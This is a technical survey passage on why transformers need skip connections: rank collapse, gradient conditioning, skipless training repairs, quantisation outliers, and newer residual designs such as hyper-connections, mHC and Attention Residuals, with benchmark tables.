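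The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. Like the older lenses, it mostly works with single-token concepts. Before 38%, all three lenses give noise and almost never agree. Gurnee and colleagues say that either their lens breaks down there or the early states contain no concepts that a linear method could decode.

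One experiment didn't depend on any lens. It replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. No affine map can turn the smooth response into the abrupt one, because affine maps send equal steps to equal steps. At least for these blended inputs, then, the early layers differ from the later ones by more than a change of coordinates, and no affine translator could make up the difference. Blended embeddings never occur in normal use, so the gap may be smaller for real text.

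## Why does training fail without skip connections, and can it be repaired?

A layer without a skip connection has to use part of its capacity to re-encode its input, so we should expect a skipless network to do somewhat worse than a residual network of the same size.

When Bobby He and colleagues removed the skip connections from a standard 36-layer transformer, its training loss got stuck at about 7.5. Skipless transformers of the same depth but with modified attention reached about 3. This suggests that the standard skipless network fails because training can't find good weights. One way to check is to change only the starting weights or the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. If the network then trains well, it already had enough capacity.

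### What the identity does for the gradient

Training calculates gradients from the output backwards. Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state $x_l$, and let $D_l$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F_l$. In a skipless network, the chain rule gives

$$g_l = D_l^\top D_{l+1}^\top \cdots D_{L-1}^\top\, g_L$$

and with skip connections it gives

$$g_l = (I + D_l)^\top (I + D_{l+1})^\top \cdots (I + D_{L-1})^\top\, g_L$$

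A layer's weights learn only from the gradient that reaches the layer's output, so the layer can't learn from anything that this product destroys.

Suppose the state has two entries and every $D_l$ multiplies the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. Backpropagating through 12 layers without skip connections multiplies the gradient's two entries by about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ and $10^{-12}$. With skip connections, each layer multiplies them by 1.2 and 1.1, which comes to about 8.9 and 3.1 over all 12 layers.

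Without skip connections the gradient is tiny, but that is the easier problem to fix, because normalisation layers rescale the signal and Adam divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient. The harder problem is the ratio between the two entries, which is 4,096 without skip connections and 2.8 with them. A matrix's condition number is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any vector. When it is large, a step size small enough for the steep directions barely moves the weights in the shallow ones. In a real network these directions are mixtures of many weights, so rescaling each weight's step separately doesn't make them equally steep.

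Batch normalisation can keep gradients at a healthy size while leaving them badly conditioned. This may explain why Kaiming He and colleagues could rule out vanishing gradients in 2015 and still have a network that wouldn't train.

The product can also make the gradients for different images nearly unrelated. Two images activate different neurons, so their matrices $D_l$ differ, and after many layers the two products may have little in common. Knowing that a weight change helps with one image then doesn't help us predict its effect on the other. With skip connections, the identity gives both products a large shared part if the $D_l$ are small.

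The identity doesn't guarantee a good gradient. If the derivative of every layer's update were 0.5, the gradient would grow 130-fold over 12 residual layers, and a derivative of −1 would cancel the identity. The argument that the identity preserves the gradient applies when updates are small or unrelated to the state, as they roughly are at the start of training.

Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, write out both products for a transformer and argue that attention is the part that limits training. In a randomly initialised transformer, a token's scores with all the other tokens are nearly equal, so with $n$ tokens the softmax gives each a weight of about $1/n$. Every token then receives nearly the same average. Their analysis assumes that the worst-conditioned block limits the whole network. They say this isn't always true, and they didn't check it directly.

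### Tokens that become alike

Repeated averaging makes the tokens' states more and more similar. Take two tokens with states $(1, r)$ and $(1, -r)$, and one attention head whose matrices are all the identity, without the usual division of the scores. Each token's score with itself is $1 + r^2$, and its score with the other is $1 - r^2$. After the softmax and the weighted average, the states are $(1, r')$ and $(1, -r')$ with

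$$r' = r \tanh(r^2)$$

For small $r$ this is about $r^3$. Starting from $r = 1$, the states develop as follows:

| Attention layers | $r$ without skip connections | Cosine between the tokens, without | Cosine between the tokens, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.00025 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

If the attention weights were fixed, the difference between tokens would shrink by the same factor at every layer. It shrinks faster because the weights depend on the states. As the tokens become alike, their attention scores become more equal, and the next layer mixes them more thoroughly.

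Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, prove this for attention-only networks in general. Subtract from every token the one vector that best fits all of them, and let $\rho_l$ be the size of what is left at layer $l$. Then

$$\rho_{l+1} \le c\,\rho_l^3$$

where $c$ depends on the weights. Over $L$ layers the exponent is $3^L$, so the differences vanish doubly exponentially. They call the result rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows (one per token) are all the same has rank 1. The bound guarantees collapse only if the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but in their experiments it was much more widespread.

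MLPs slow the collapse because they can push tokens apart again. Layer normalisation doesn't prevent it, because rescaling can't restore a lost dimension. With skip connections, Dong and colleagues prove only that for some weights the differences between tokens never shrink. For example, if all the value matrices are zero, the input passes through unchanged.

In the two-token example, skip connections don't always stop the tokens from becoming more alike. If $r$ starts at 0.3 instead of 1, the cosine between the tokens rises from 0.83 to 0.99 in three layers, even with skip connections. The difference between the tokens grows, but more slowly than their shared first entry, which doubles at every layer. Bobby He and colleagues cite earlier work by Noci and others, who found that transformers with skip connections but no normalisation can collapse, and that multiplying the updates by $1/\sqrt{L}$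 helps. He and colleagues also saw collapse in deep post-norm models made only of attention layers.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) adds that spreading attention over more tokens doesn't always make them more alike, because the outcome also depends on the value and output matrices and on the strength of the skip connection. If the tokens $(1, r)$ and $(1, -r)$ each attend equally to both, each receives the average, $(1, 0)$. Without a skip connection, they become identical whatever the matrices are. With one, the matrices can flip the sign of the average, so the layer adds $(-1, 0)$ and the tokens become $(0, r)$ and $(0, -r)$, which point in opposite directions.

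Rank collapse also stops the queries and keys from learning. Once all the tokens have the same value vector, every weighted average of those vectors is the same, so changing the queries or keys doesn't affect the output and their gradients are zero.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether removing skip connections causes harm even when training succeeds. They trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, and gave it the correct positions at every step so that it could learn without a skip connection. It learned to predict the next step almost perfectly. They then made it continue from its own predictions, which is like running a deep skipless network that repeats one layer. With 32 numbers per state, the two points converged to the same place. With 128 numbers, the convergence was hardly noticeable, and adding a skip connection or an MLP stopped or greatly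 slowed it. So a network can learn each step well and still lose the difference between its tokens over many layers.

They also deleted the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and the tokens' states quickly collapsed. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence, because the deletion gave the MLPs inputs unlike any from training.

### Attention needs its skip connection more than the MLP does

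Rank collapse is the extreme case of bad conditioning, since a matrix of identical rows has an infinite condition number. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Always Skip Attention*, studied milder cases. Without the softmax, an attention layer multiplies the matrix of token states $X$ by weights to get

$$X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top X W_V$$

The input $X$ appears three times in the attention formula, so attention can cube the condition number of $X$. In an MLP without its activation function, $X$ appears only once, so the MLP can multiply the condition number only by a constant.

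The third power is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that attention is badly conditioned. The proof also assumes that random weight matrices are almost perfectly conditioned, but large square ones are not. The measurements are more convincing. In a trained vision transformer, the condition number of attention's output was nearly $10^6$ without the skip connection and around $10^3$ with it. The MLP's output had a condition number of around $10^3$ with or without a skip connection.

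They then trained a 12-layer vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, removing one kind of skip connection from every layer. Accuracy dropped by about 2 percentage points without the MLP skip connections and by about 22 without the attention skip connections. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the model without attention skip connections didn't train at all. Removing the skip connections from ConvMixer, a similar network that mixes image patches by convolution instead of attention, changed its accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

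Deleting skip connections from a network that is already trained can give the same pattern. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) tested this on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Setting the skip path around the MLP to zero left the model's accuracy unchanged, while doing the same for attention raised the loss from almost zero to 19.1, far worse than guessing. This test differs from training without skip connections, since the model had learned to rely on both paths.

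*A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (Babariya, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison for language models. Babariya trained GPT-style pre-norm models of two sizes. The smaller models have 6 layers and 10 million weights, and were trained on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time. The larger ones have 12 layers and 124 million weights, and were trained on web pages. The table gives the mean validation loss, with the number of runs in brackets.

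| Skip connections kept | 10 million weights | 124 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.499 (1) | 4.577 (5) |
| Attention only | 1.580 (8) | 6.037 (5) |
| MLP only | 3.350 (3) | 7.569 (5) |
| Neither | 3.356 (1) | 7.584 (1) |

Removing the attention skip connections raised the loss almost as much as removing all of them. In the larger model, a loss of 7.569 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, close to the 1,700 of Jeong and colleagues' small skipless transformer. Removing the MLP's skip connections raised the loss only a little in the small model but a lot in the large one, where it varied widely across five runs, from 5.66 to 6.51. Each of those runs still had a lower loss than any of the five that kept only the MLP's skip connections.

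These results were hard to reproduce. In Babariya's first implementation, removing either kind of skip connection was as bad as removing both, at both model sizes. A second implementation gave the asymmetry in the table, but a repeat on different hardware gave the small attention-only model losses of 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13, and 3.35 is as bad as having no skip connections. In a later sweep, eight runs all gave losses close to 1.580. He never found the cause of these differences. The implementations differed in several ways, including how they sampled the validation text.

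The large model's baseline, which has both kinds of skip connection, reached 4.577 in the five-run comparison but 3.263 in an earlier run with the same number of training steps. The absolute numbers therefore depend heavily on the setup, and only the ranking within one sweep means much.

Another of Babariya's experiments helps explain the loss of 3.35 without attention skip connections. He kept those connections in the small model but let each token attend only to itself, so the model had to predict the next character from the current one alone. The loss was 2.49, and it fell to 1.57 when each layer could also attend to one previous character. The model without attention skip connections had access to the whole text but still did worse than the model limited to the current character. It had apparently lost even the information about the current character, as rank collapse would predict.

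### Repairs that change the attention

If averaging is the problem, one can limit how much each layer averages. Bobby He and colleagues do this by deciding in advance how similar any two tokens should be at each depth, then calculating the attention weights that produce this similarity.

Suppose two tokens start with perpendicular states of length 1. To bring their cosine similarity to 0.5 in one layer, the second token's state should become 0.5 times the first plus 0.87 times itself. The first token can't attend to later tokens, so its state stays the same. To raise the similarity to 0.6 in the next layer, the second state should become 0.14 times the first plus 0.92 times itself. The similarity rises slowly to a chosen limit below 1.

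Their best version also makes similarity decay with distance. At initialization, neighbouring tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.995 in the last layer, and tokens 100 places apart have about 0.61. They get these weights by adding fixed numbers to the attention scores and starting the query matrix at zero, so that only the fixed numbers count at first. They also rescale each token's output, because softmax weights add up to 1 and the weights in the example add up to more.

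These networks train, but slowly, and the deeper ones take the longest. The table shows the loss of skipless networks on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Training steps | 36 layers | 72 layers | 108 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

On C4, a large collection of web text, skipless transformers needed five times as much training as a standard transformer to reach the same training loss. The Adam optimiser may be part of the reason. Earlier researchers had reportedly trained skipless convolutional networks on ImageNet as fast as residual ones by reshaping the activation functions and using a second-order optimiser, which takes account of how the weights interact. At the time, no such optimiser was well established for transformers.

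They also tried replacing the attention matrix $A$ with $\alpha I + \beta A$, starting training with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. They note that this is not strictly skipless, because it adds a skip connection inside the attention layer.

Later work on the same approach, *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023), removed only the attention skip connections and used an improved form of the modified attention. The models avoided rank collapse but trained more slowly than standard ones. Limiting the size of each update to the value and output matrices recovered the lost speed, and the simplified models then matched standard ones per training step. Babariya considers these results consistent with his own ranking, since removing the MLP's skip connections slowed training a lot but wasn't catastrophic.

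### Changing only the starting weights

The cleaner test leaves the architecture alone. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji and colleagues keep the standard attention layer and choose its starting weights so that

$$W_Q W_K^\top = \alpha Z + \beta I$$

where $Z$ is random. The score between two tokens with states $a$ and $b$ then includes $\beta\, a \cdot b$, which is usually largest when a token is compared with itself. So each token starts out attending mostly to itself, provided the tokens' states are different enough.

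They also set $W_V$ and $W_O$ so that their product is a random rotation (or reflection) times a constant. At the start of training, each attention layer therefore passes on most of what a token contains, but randomly rotated. This preserves the information but not the coordinates, like the second kind of drift in the example with the 30° rotations. If such a network trains well, training doesn't need neighbouring layers to start with shared coordinates.

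They trained ViT-Base, a 12-layer vision transformer, on ImageNet for 300 epochs with either AdamW, the common variant of Adam, or SOAP, a second-order optimiser. SOAP rescales steps along combinations of weights instead of one weight at a time, so it should handle bad conditioning better. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

| Network | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 80.3 | 80.1 |
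| Skipless, standard starting weights | 61.4 | 77.0 |
| Skipless, new starting weights | 78.1 | 80.8 |

All the networks have the same number of weights. Under AdamW, removing the skip connections lowers performance by 18.9 points. The new starting weights alone recover 16.7 of these points, changing the optimiser alone recovers 15.6, and using both recovers slightly more than the full 18.9. A 12-layer network evidently doesn't need skip connections to have enough capacity for this task.

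The skipless network's half-point lead over the residual network is less certain. Ji and colleagues turned off drop path for a fair comparison. This regularisation method randomly skips layers during training, so it needs skip connections. In *Always Skip Attention*, a ViT-Base with skip connections reached 81.0% under a different training setup. The result is good evidence that the skipless network matches the residual one, but not that it is better.

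### Do skip connections make features worse?

Ji and colleagues argue that skip connections harm what a network learns. In their view, a deep network should build more abstract features at each layer, and skip connections interrupt this by adding features from early layers back into late ones. As evidence, they note that trained transformers lose little performance when some deep layers are pruned.

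To test this, they trained 12-layer vision transformers without labels, using a method called DINO, and measured how useful the features were for other tasks. For segmentation, they trained a linear classifier on one layer's states to label what each part of an image shows. For object discovery, an existing algorithm used the states to find the main object in an image, with no further training. All models in the table trained for 300 epochs, and higher scores are better.

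| Task and dataset | AdamW, with skips | AdamW, skipless | SOAP, with skips | SOAP, skipless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, VOC2012 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 51.3 | 57.6 |
| Segmentation, COCO-Stuff | 24.6 | 24.9 | 21.3 | 23.5 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 23.7 | 22.5 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| Object discovery, VOC2012 | 32.3 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
| Object discovery, COCO20k | 21.2 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 46.7 |

The gains in object discovery are large. A 9-layer skipless network also scored higher on this task than the 12-layer residual network, though only by 2 or 3 points.

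The segmentation results are more mixed. When the classifier could use several layers at once, the SOAP-trained skipless model did better than the residual one on all three datasets at 200 epochs, but worse on all three at 300. Ji and colleagues suggest that residual networks do better on ADE20K's crowded scenes because their states mix information from several layers.

The experiments don't isolate the proposed cause, because the skipless models differ from the others in their starting weights as well as their skip connections. The optimiser also matters a great deal. Switching the residual model from AdamW to SOAP raised its object discovery score on VOC2012 by 17 points, compared with 21 for removing the skip connections. Still, the large gains show that a network can have very good features without a running sum.

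Sun, Song and colleagues attribute the prunable layers to pre-norm rather than to skip connections, because post-norm models also have skip connections but depend most on their deep layers.

### Skipless language models and low-precision numbers

All of this work used images and 12-layer networks, and the method struggles with deeper ones, according to the follow-up study, *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026). In it, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues trained 24-layer language models for 50,000 steps on educational web pages. They kept the orthogonal starting weights, used the second-order optimiser KL Shampoo, and multiplied the attention scores by a factor that shrinks with depth, to control how concentrated each layer's attention is.

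Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits. Suppose most of a state's entries lie between −4 and 4. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so evenly spaced values over this range are 0.03 apart. If a single entry reaches 80, the range has to grow to ±80 and the spacing to 0.6, leaving only about 13 values for the ordinary entries. The outlier entries common in large transformers therefore make quantisation less accurate.

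Their explanation uses excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so it is 0 for a bell curve. Let the entries of $x$ be independent, with equal variance and excess kurtosis $\gamma$. Leaving out the activation function, a skipless layer computes each new entry as a weighted sum of all the old ones:

$$y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{d} W_{ij}\, x_i$$

If all $d$ weights are about the same size, the excess kurtosis of $y_j$ is about $\gamma/d$. As in the central limit theorem, averaging dilutes an extreme value in any one entry. With a skip connection, $y_j$ also includes $x_j$ itself, whose extreme values are not averaged out. Ji and colleagues prove that the excess kurtosis is then of order $\gamma + 1/d$.

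For $\gamma = 10$ and $d = 1000$, mixing alone reduces the excess kurtosis to 0.01. If the layer instead adds the mixture to the old state, the excess kurtosis is 9.8 when the mixture is a tenth as long as the state and 2.5 when the two are equally long. So the skip connection preserves outliers mostly when updates are small, as they are in the deep layers of many pre-norm models. The lemma only sets an upper limit, so it explains why outliers persist in residual networks but not why they appear.

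The same argument applies to coordinates. With a skip connection, entry 5 of one state is mostly entry 5 of the previous one, whereas a dense matrix mixes all the entries, so no output entry corresponds to a single input entry. A layer without a skip connection could still copy each entry to the same position, but then the outliers would remain too.

The matrices stay evenly mixed during training only with the right optimiser. Ji and colleagues show that a simplified Adam distorts an orthogonal matrix faster than a simplified second-order optimiser does, because it updates each weight separately. In the trained models, the residual networks had heavy-tailed states even with KL Shampoo, while the skipless network's states stayed close to a normal distribution, with an excess kurtosis of 0.26 in layer 16 at the end of training.

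They then measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, with the weights at 8 bits and the states at different precisions:

| Precision of the states | With skips, AdamW | With skips, KL Shampoo | Skipless, KL Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (16-bit, weights too) | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.435 |
| 12 bits | 0.378 | 0.453 | 0.433 |
| 8 bits | 0.369 | 0.402 | 0.429 |
| 6 bits | 0.380 | 0.348 | 0.414 |

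The skipless model scores slightly lower than the residual models at full precision, but its score drops much less when the states have few bits. Random guessing on these tests would score about 0.35, so even the best models are only about 0.1 above chance. At 6 bits, the residual models have lost most or all of their margin over chance, while the skipless model keeps most of its smaller margin.

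Ji and colleagues deliberately used a simple quantisation method because, they say, common techniques for handling outliers could hide the difference between the architectures. They report that the result also held with one such technique.

The skipless model with KL Shampoo also ran more slowly, at 1.70 steps per second, compared with 4.77 for the residual model with AdamW. Muon, an optimiser that needs less compute, reached 4.60 but ended with a higher loss.

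### Must a skipless network re-encode everything?

Repaired networks that are strictly skipless still have to re-encode the information that later layers need, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output, whatever the starting weights. Even so, in the ImageNet experiment, a 12-layer network of this kind learned and did not do much worse than a residual one.

The repairs work by making it easy for layers to pass information along. In a residual layer, the skip connection does this however much the weights change. In the repaired networks, attention initially passes on each token's state largely intact, but training can undo this, which may be why these networks depend so much on the optimiser.

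Re-encoding therefore seems less of a burden than the word "must" suggests, at least in small models. The models tested were much smaller than those in current use. The language models in the quantisation study were still slightly worse at full precision, and the skipless transformers with 36 to 108 layers needed several times the usual training.

These studies measured accuracy, features and outliers, but did not test whether the layers of a trained skipless network share coordinates. The repaired networks could be used to test this. Veit and colleagues deleted layers from a ResNet but had no skipless network of the same depth for comparison. A skipless ViT-Base has the same depth, width and accuracy as its residual counterpart, so deleting or swapping layers in both would separate the effect of the skip connections from that of depth.

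## What changes when the single running sum is replaced?

In a standard transformer, every layer's output is added with a fixed weight of 1 to one vector. Some recent models change this rule.

With a single running sum, each new update is small relative to the growing sum, as Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*. Sun, Song and colleagues attribute the weak later layers of pre-norm models to the same growth. A layer also can't choose which earlier outputs to read. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the example that layer 30 cannot re-read the output of layer 3 separately from everything added since. This is slightly too strong, because a head can still read a subspace that no other layer writes to, but a crowded stream has few such subspaces.

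A network can keep several running sums instead of one, or it can store the layers' outputs separately and let each layer combine them in its own way.

### Hyper-connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, give each token $n$ parallel streams of $d$ numbers each. Write them as a matrix $X_l$ with one row per stream. The update is

$$X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + b_l\,F_l(a_l^\top X_l)$$

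The $n$ read weights $a_l$ combine the streams into one vector, the layer's input. The $n$ write weights $b_l$ set how much of the layer's output goes into each stream. The $n \times n$ mixing matrix $H_l$ combines the old streams with one another. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the update is the ordinary residual update. Attention and the MLP still work on $d$ numbers, so they need no more computation than before.

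All the streams start as copies of the embedding, and the model sums them before the unembedding. In the better-performing version, the network also predicts the weights for each token from the current streams.

One stream with learned weights isn't enough, because a single weight on the old state scales everything in it equally. The network can't turn down layer 3's output without also turning down layer 2's. In a test with a language model of 1 billion weights, the validation loss was 2.811 with ordinary skip connections, 2.819 with one stream, 2.781 with four streams and 2.778 with eight. Zhu and colleagues report that with multiple streams, the training loss of a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights fell 1.8 times as fast as with ordinary skip connections, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was 6 points higher.

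The inputs of neighbouring layers were also much less similar than in a pre-norm model. Two layers can get quite different inputs just by weighting the same streams differently, so this doesn't mean that the coordinates changed.

### Keeping the streams from exploding

Without limits on $H_l$, the product of mixing matrices that carries the old content forward can grow very large. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this growth in a DeepSeek model with 27 billion weights. The largest row or column sum of the product, which should be about 1 if the skip path preserves the signal, reached about 3,000. The training loss jumped at around step 12,000.

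Their fix, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every $H_l$ doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and that every row and every column sums to 1. Take two streams with $d = 2$ and compare these matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the second is doubly stochastic. One mixing step, before the layer adds anything, gives:

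| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Sum of the streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| First matrix | (3.2, 0.4) | (1.6, 2) | (4.8, 2.4) |
| Second matrix | (2.6, 0.4) | (1.4, 1.6) | (4, 2) |

The first matrix multiplies the sum of the streams by 1.2, so 44 steps multiply it by about 3,000. The second matrix doesn't change the sum, because its columns sum to 1. Its rows also sum to 1, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and can't be larger than the largest of them. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold over any number of layers.

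The average of the streams therefore changes only when a layer writes to it. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) states as a theorem that mHC is exactly a residual network on the mean. The differences between the streams can still shrink. In the example, each step reduces them to 60% of their previous size, so only 0.6% remains after ten steps. Keeping the streams distinct requires $H_l$ to stay close to the identity.

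The constraint holds only approximately. The network predicts a matrix, makes every entry positive by exponentiating it, and then alternately rescales the columns and rows 20 times. The last step rescales the rows, which leaves the column sums slightly off. Xie and colleagues measured a worst-case gain of about 1.6 over the whole network, far below 3,000.

The table shows some of their benchmark scores for the 27-billion-weight model, in percent:

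| Benchmark | Ordinary | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

Most of the gain comes from having several streams, since even the unstable version without the constraint easily beats the ordinary model. The constraint adds a little on most tests and makes training smoother. Even after a lot of engineering, training took 6.7% longer than with ordinary skip connections.

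In an independent test, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026, *Hyperloop Transformers*) found much smaller gains from mHC. Compared with ordinary transformers, mHC lowered perplexity from 14.65 to 14.55 at 240 million weights, from 10.19 to 10.07 at 1 billion and from 8.60 to 8.57 at 2 billion. Without DeepSeek's specialised code, mHC also trained 35% to 40% more slowly.

### Streams and coordinates

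The mixing matrix combines streams, not the $d$ entries within a stream. In the two-stream example, the first entry of each new stream depends only on the first entries of the old ones. In matrix terms, $H_l$ multiplies $X_l$ from the left, while a rotation $R$ of the coordinates multiplies it from the right, and the order doesn't matter:

$$(H_l X_l)R = H_l (X_l R)$$

Mixing the streams can't rotate their coordinates. The streams also start as copies of one embedding, and every layer adds the same vector to all of them, with a different weight for each. Each stream is therefore a weighted sum of the same vectors, and a direction that means "this word is a name" in one stream has the same meaning in the others.

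This gives layers the same reason to share coordinates as an ordinary skip connection does, and no stronger one.

Hyper-connections add a new kind of freedom, because the streams have no fixed identity. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, point out that renumbering the streams and their weights together leaves the model's computation unchanged. The numbering could also change between layers, with stream 2 at one layer continuing as stream 3 at the next, since a matrix that only swaps two streams is doubly stochastic. In the small language models they trained, the mixing matrices were close to the identity after the first few layers, so the streams mostly kept their numbers.

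Alimaskina and colleagues then fixed most of the mixing matrices to the identity and trained only every sixth one. On held-out web text, perplexity went from 26.22 to 25.93 in their medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On a different web collection, the large model did clearly worse, with perplexity rising from 50.95 to 55.15. The small changes on the first dataset seem to conflict with an ablation by Xie and colleagues, in which learned mixing accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss. But Xie and colleagues added mixing before the read and write weights, so they never tested those weights without mixing.

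Some developers have dropped the mixing altogether. Identity hyper-connections fix $H_l$ to the identity, so each layer controls only how it reads from and writes to the streams. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *GHC* that this performs about as well as mHC with less overhead. In their largest test, a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion weights, the loss was 1.705 with ordinary skip connections and 1.690 with identity hyper-connections. It fell to 1.678 when different groups of heads or experts could also read different mixtures of the streams.

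### Attention Residuals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the sum with a weighted average over all earlier outputs. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of the $i$-th sublayer. The input to sublayer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_l^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\!\big(q_l^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

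Each sublayer has a learned query vector $q_l$. The query is the same for every token, but the outputs differ between tokens, so the weights do too. The attention is over depth instead of over the text, so it doesn't mix tokens. The weights sum to 1, so the input doesn't grow just because there are more layers below. According to Raschka, in *attention residuals*, the queries start at zero, so every earlier output has equal weight at the beginning of training.

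DenseNet also keeps every layer's output, but Attention Residuals averages them back into $d$ numbers.

No layer has to re-encode anything, since every output stays available unchanged. The averaging also ties the layers' coordinates together, because a later layer couldn't undo a rotation of one output without also rotating the others in the same average. A layer that gave almost all its weight to one source would be an exception, since the two could then use coordinates private to them.

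Storing every sublayer's output takes a lot of memory, so Block AttnRes groups the sublayers into blocks, adds up the outputs within each block as usual, and attends over the block sums. A later layer can then select a block but not an individual sublayer inside it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method by training a model with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They report better results on every task they evaluated and more evenly sized updates across the network's layers.

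Two other groups have compared Attention Residuals with mHC while proposing their own designs. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Attention Residuals*, trained the three smaller sizes in the table, and Qin and colleagues trained the largest. The table gives losses on held-out text for the small models and on training text for the large one. The small models with Attention Residuals use the block version.

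| Model size (weights) | Ordinary | mHC | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 3.577 | 3.531 | 3.572 |
| 0.3 billion | 2.866 | 2.844 | 2.823 |
| 0.5 billion | 2.796 | 2.764 | 2.754 |
| 18 billion | 1.799 | 1.776 | 1.769 |

Both methods beat the ordinary sum at every size, and the gap between them is small. Each of Yu and colleagues' results comes from a single training run. Qin and colleagues trained models at several scales and estimate that an ordinary model needs 1.35 times as much compute to match the loss of one with Attention Residuals, and 1.30 times as much to match mHC. The figure for their own method, which runs several depth attentions in parallel, is 1.58.

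### Which released models use them

DeepSeek uses mHC throughout its V4 series. According to *Loopback Transformer* (Ouyang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which cites the model card, Tencent's Hy4-preview uses identity hyper-connections.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, uses Attention Residuals (Kimi, 2026). The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 to all of the model's changes together, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the new residual design. According to the report, as cited in Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Attention Residuals add an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in inference. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with Block AttnRes, in which each block covers four transformer layers.

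### What happens to the unrolled sum

A layer's input is still a sum of earlier outputs, so direct attribution still works, but each term now has its own weight. Ouyang and colleagues derive a general formula that covers both designs. For hyper-connections, the weight of layer $i$'s output in the input to layer $l$ is

$$c_{l,i} = a_l^\top H_{l-1}\cdots H_{i+1}\, b_i$$

With several streams, the weight of layer $i$'s output in layer $l$'s input comes from passing layer $i$'s write weights through the mixing steps between the two layers, then combining the results with layer $l$'s read weights. In Attention Residuals this weight is $\alpha_{l,i}$, and with ordinary skip connections it is always 1.

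In the earlier example with two neurons, the embedding was (1, 0, 0) and layer 0 wrote (0, 2, 0). Suppose that with Attention Residuals, layer 1 weights these two vectors by 0.1 and 0.9. It then reads (0.1, 1.8, 0), so its activation is 0.8 instead of 1, and it writes (0, −0.8, 2.4). If the output weights the three vectors by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the token's logit is 1.5, with 0.1 from the embedding, 0.6 from layer 0 and 0.8 from layer 1.

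The split is exact only for this run, because the weights depend on the token. As Ouyang and colleagues note, the expansion isn't a linear model of the network. Changing an early output can change the later weights as well as the later layers' outputs.

Virtual weights are harder to use in these architectures. The product $W_I^l W_O^i$ still gives the directions that one layer writes and another reads, but it is now scaled by $c_{l,i}$. Normalisation rescales all earlier layers' outputs equally at a given token, whereas $c_{l,i}$ differs between them. If $c_{l,i}$ depends on the token, you have to run the model to find it, so a map of the connections made only from the model's parameters would miss part of what decides which connections matter.

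With several streams, anyone using the logit lens has to choose what to decode. In mHC, the sum of the streams is a natural choice because mixing doesn't change it. In unconstrained hyper-connections, the mixing matrices in the remaining layers would change the sum.

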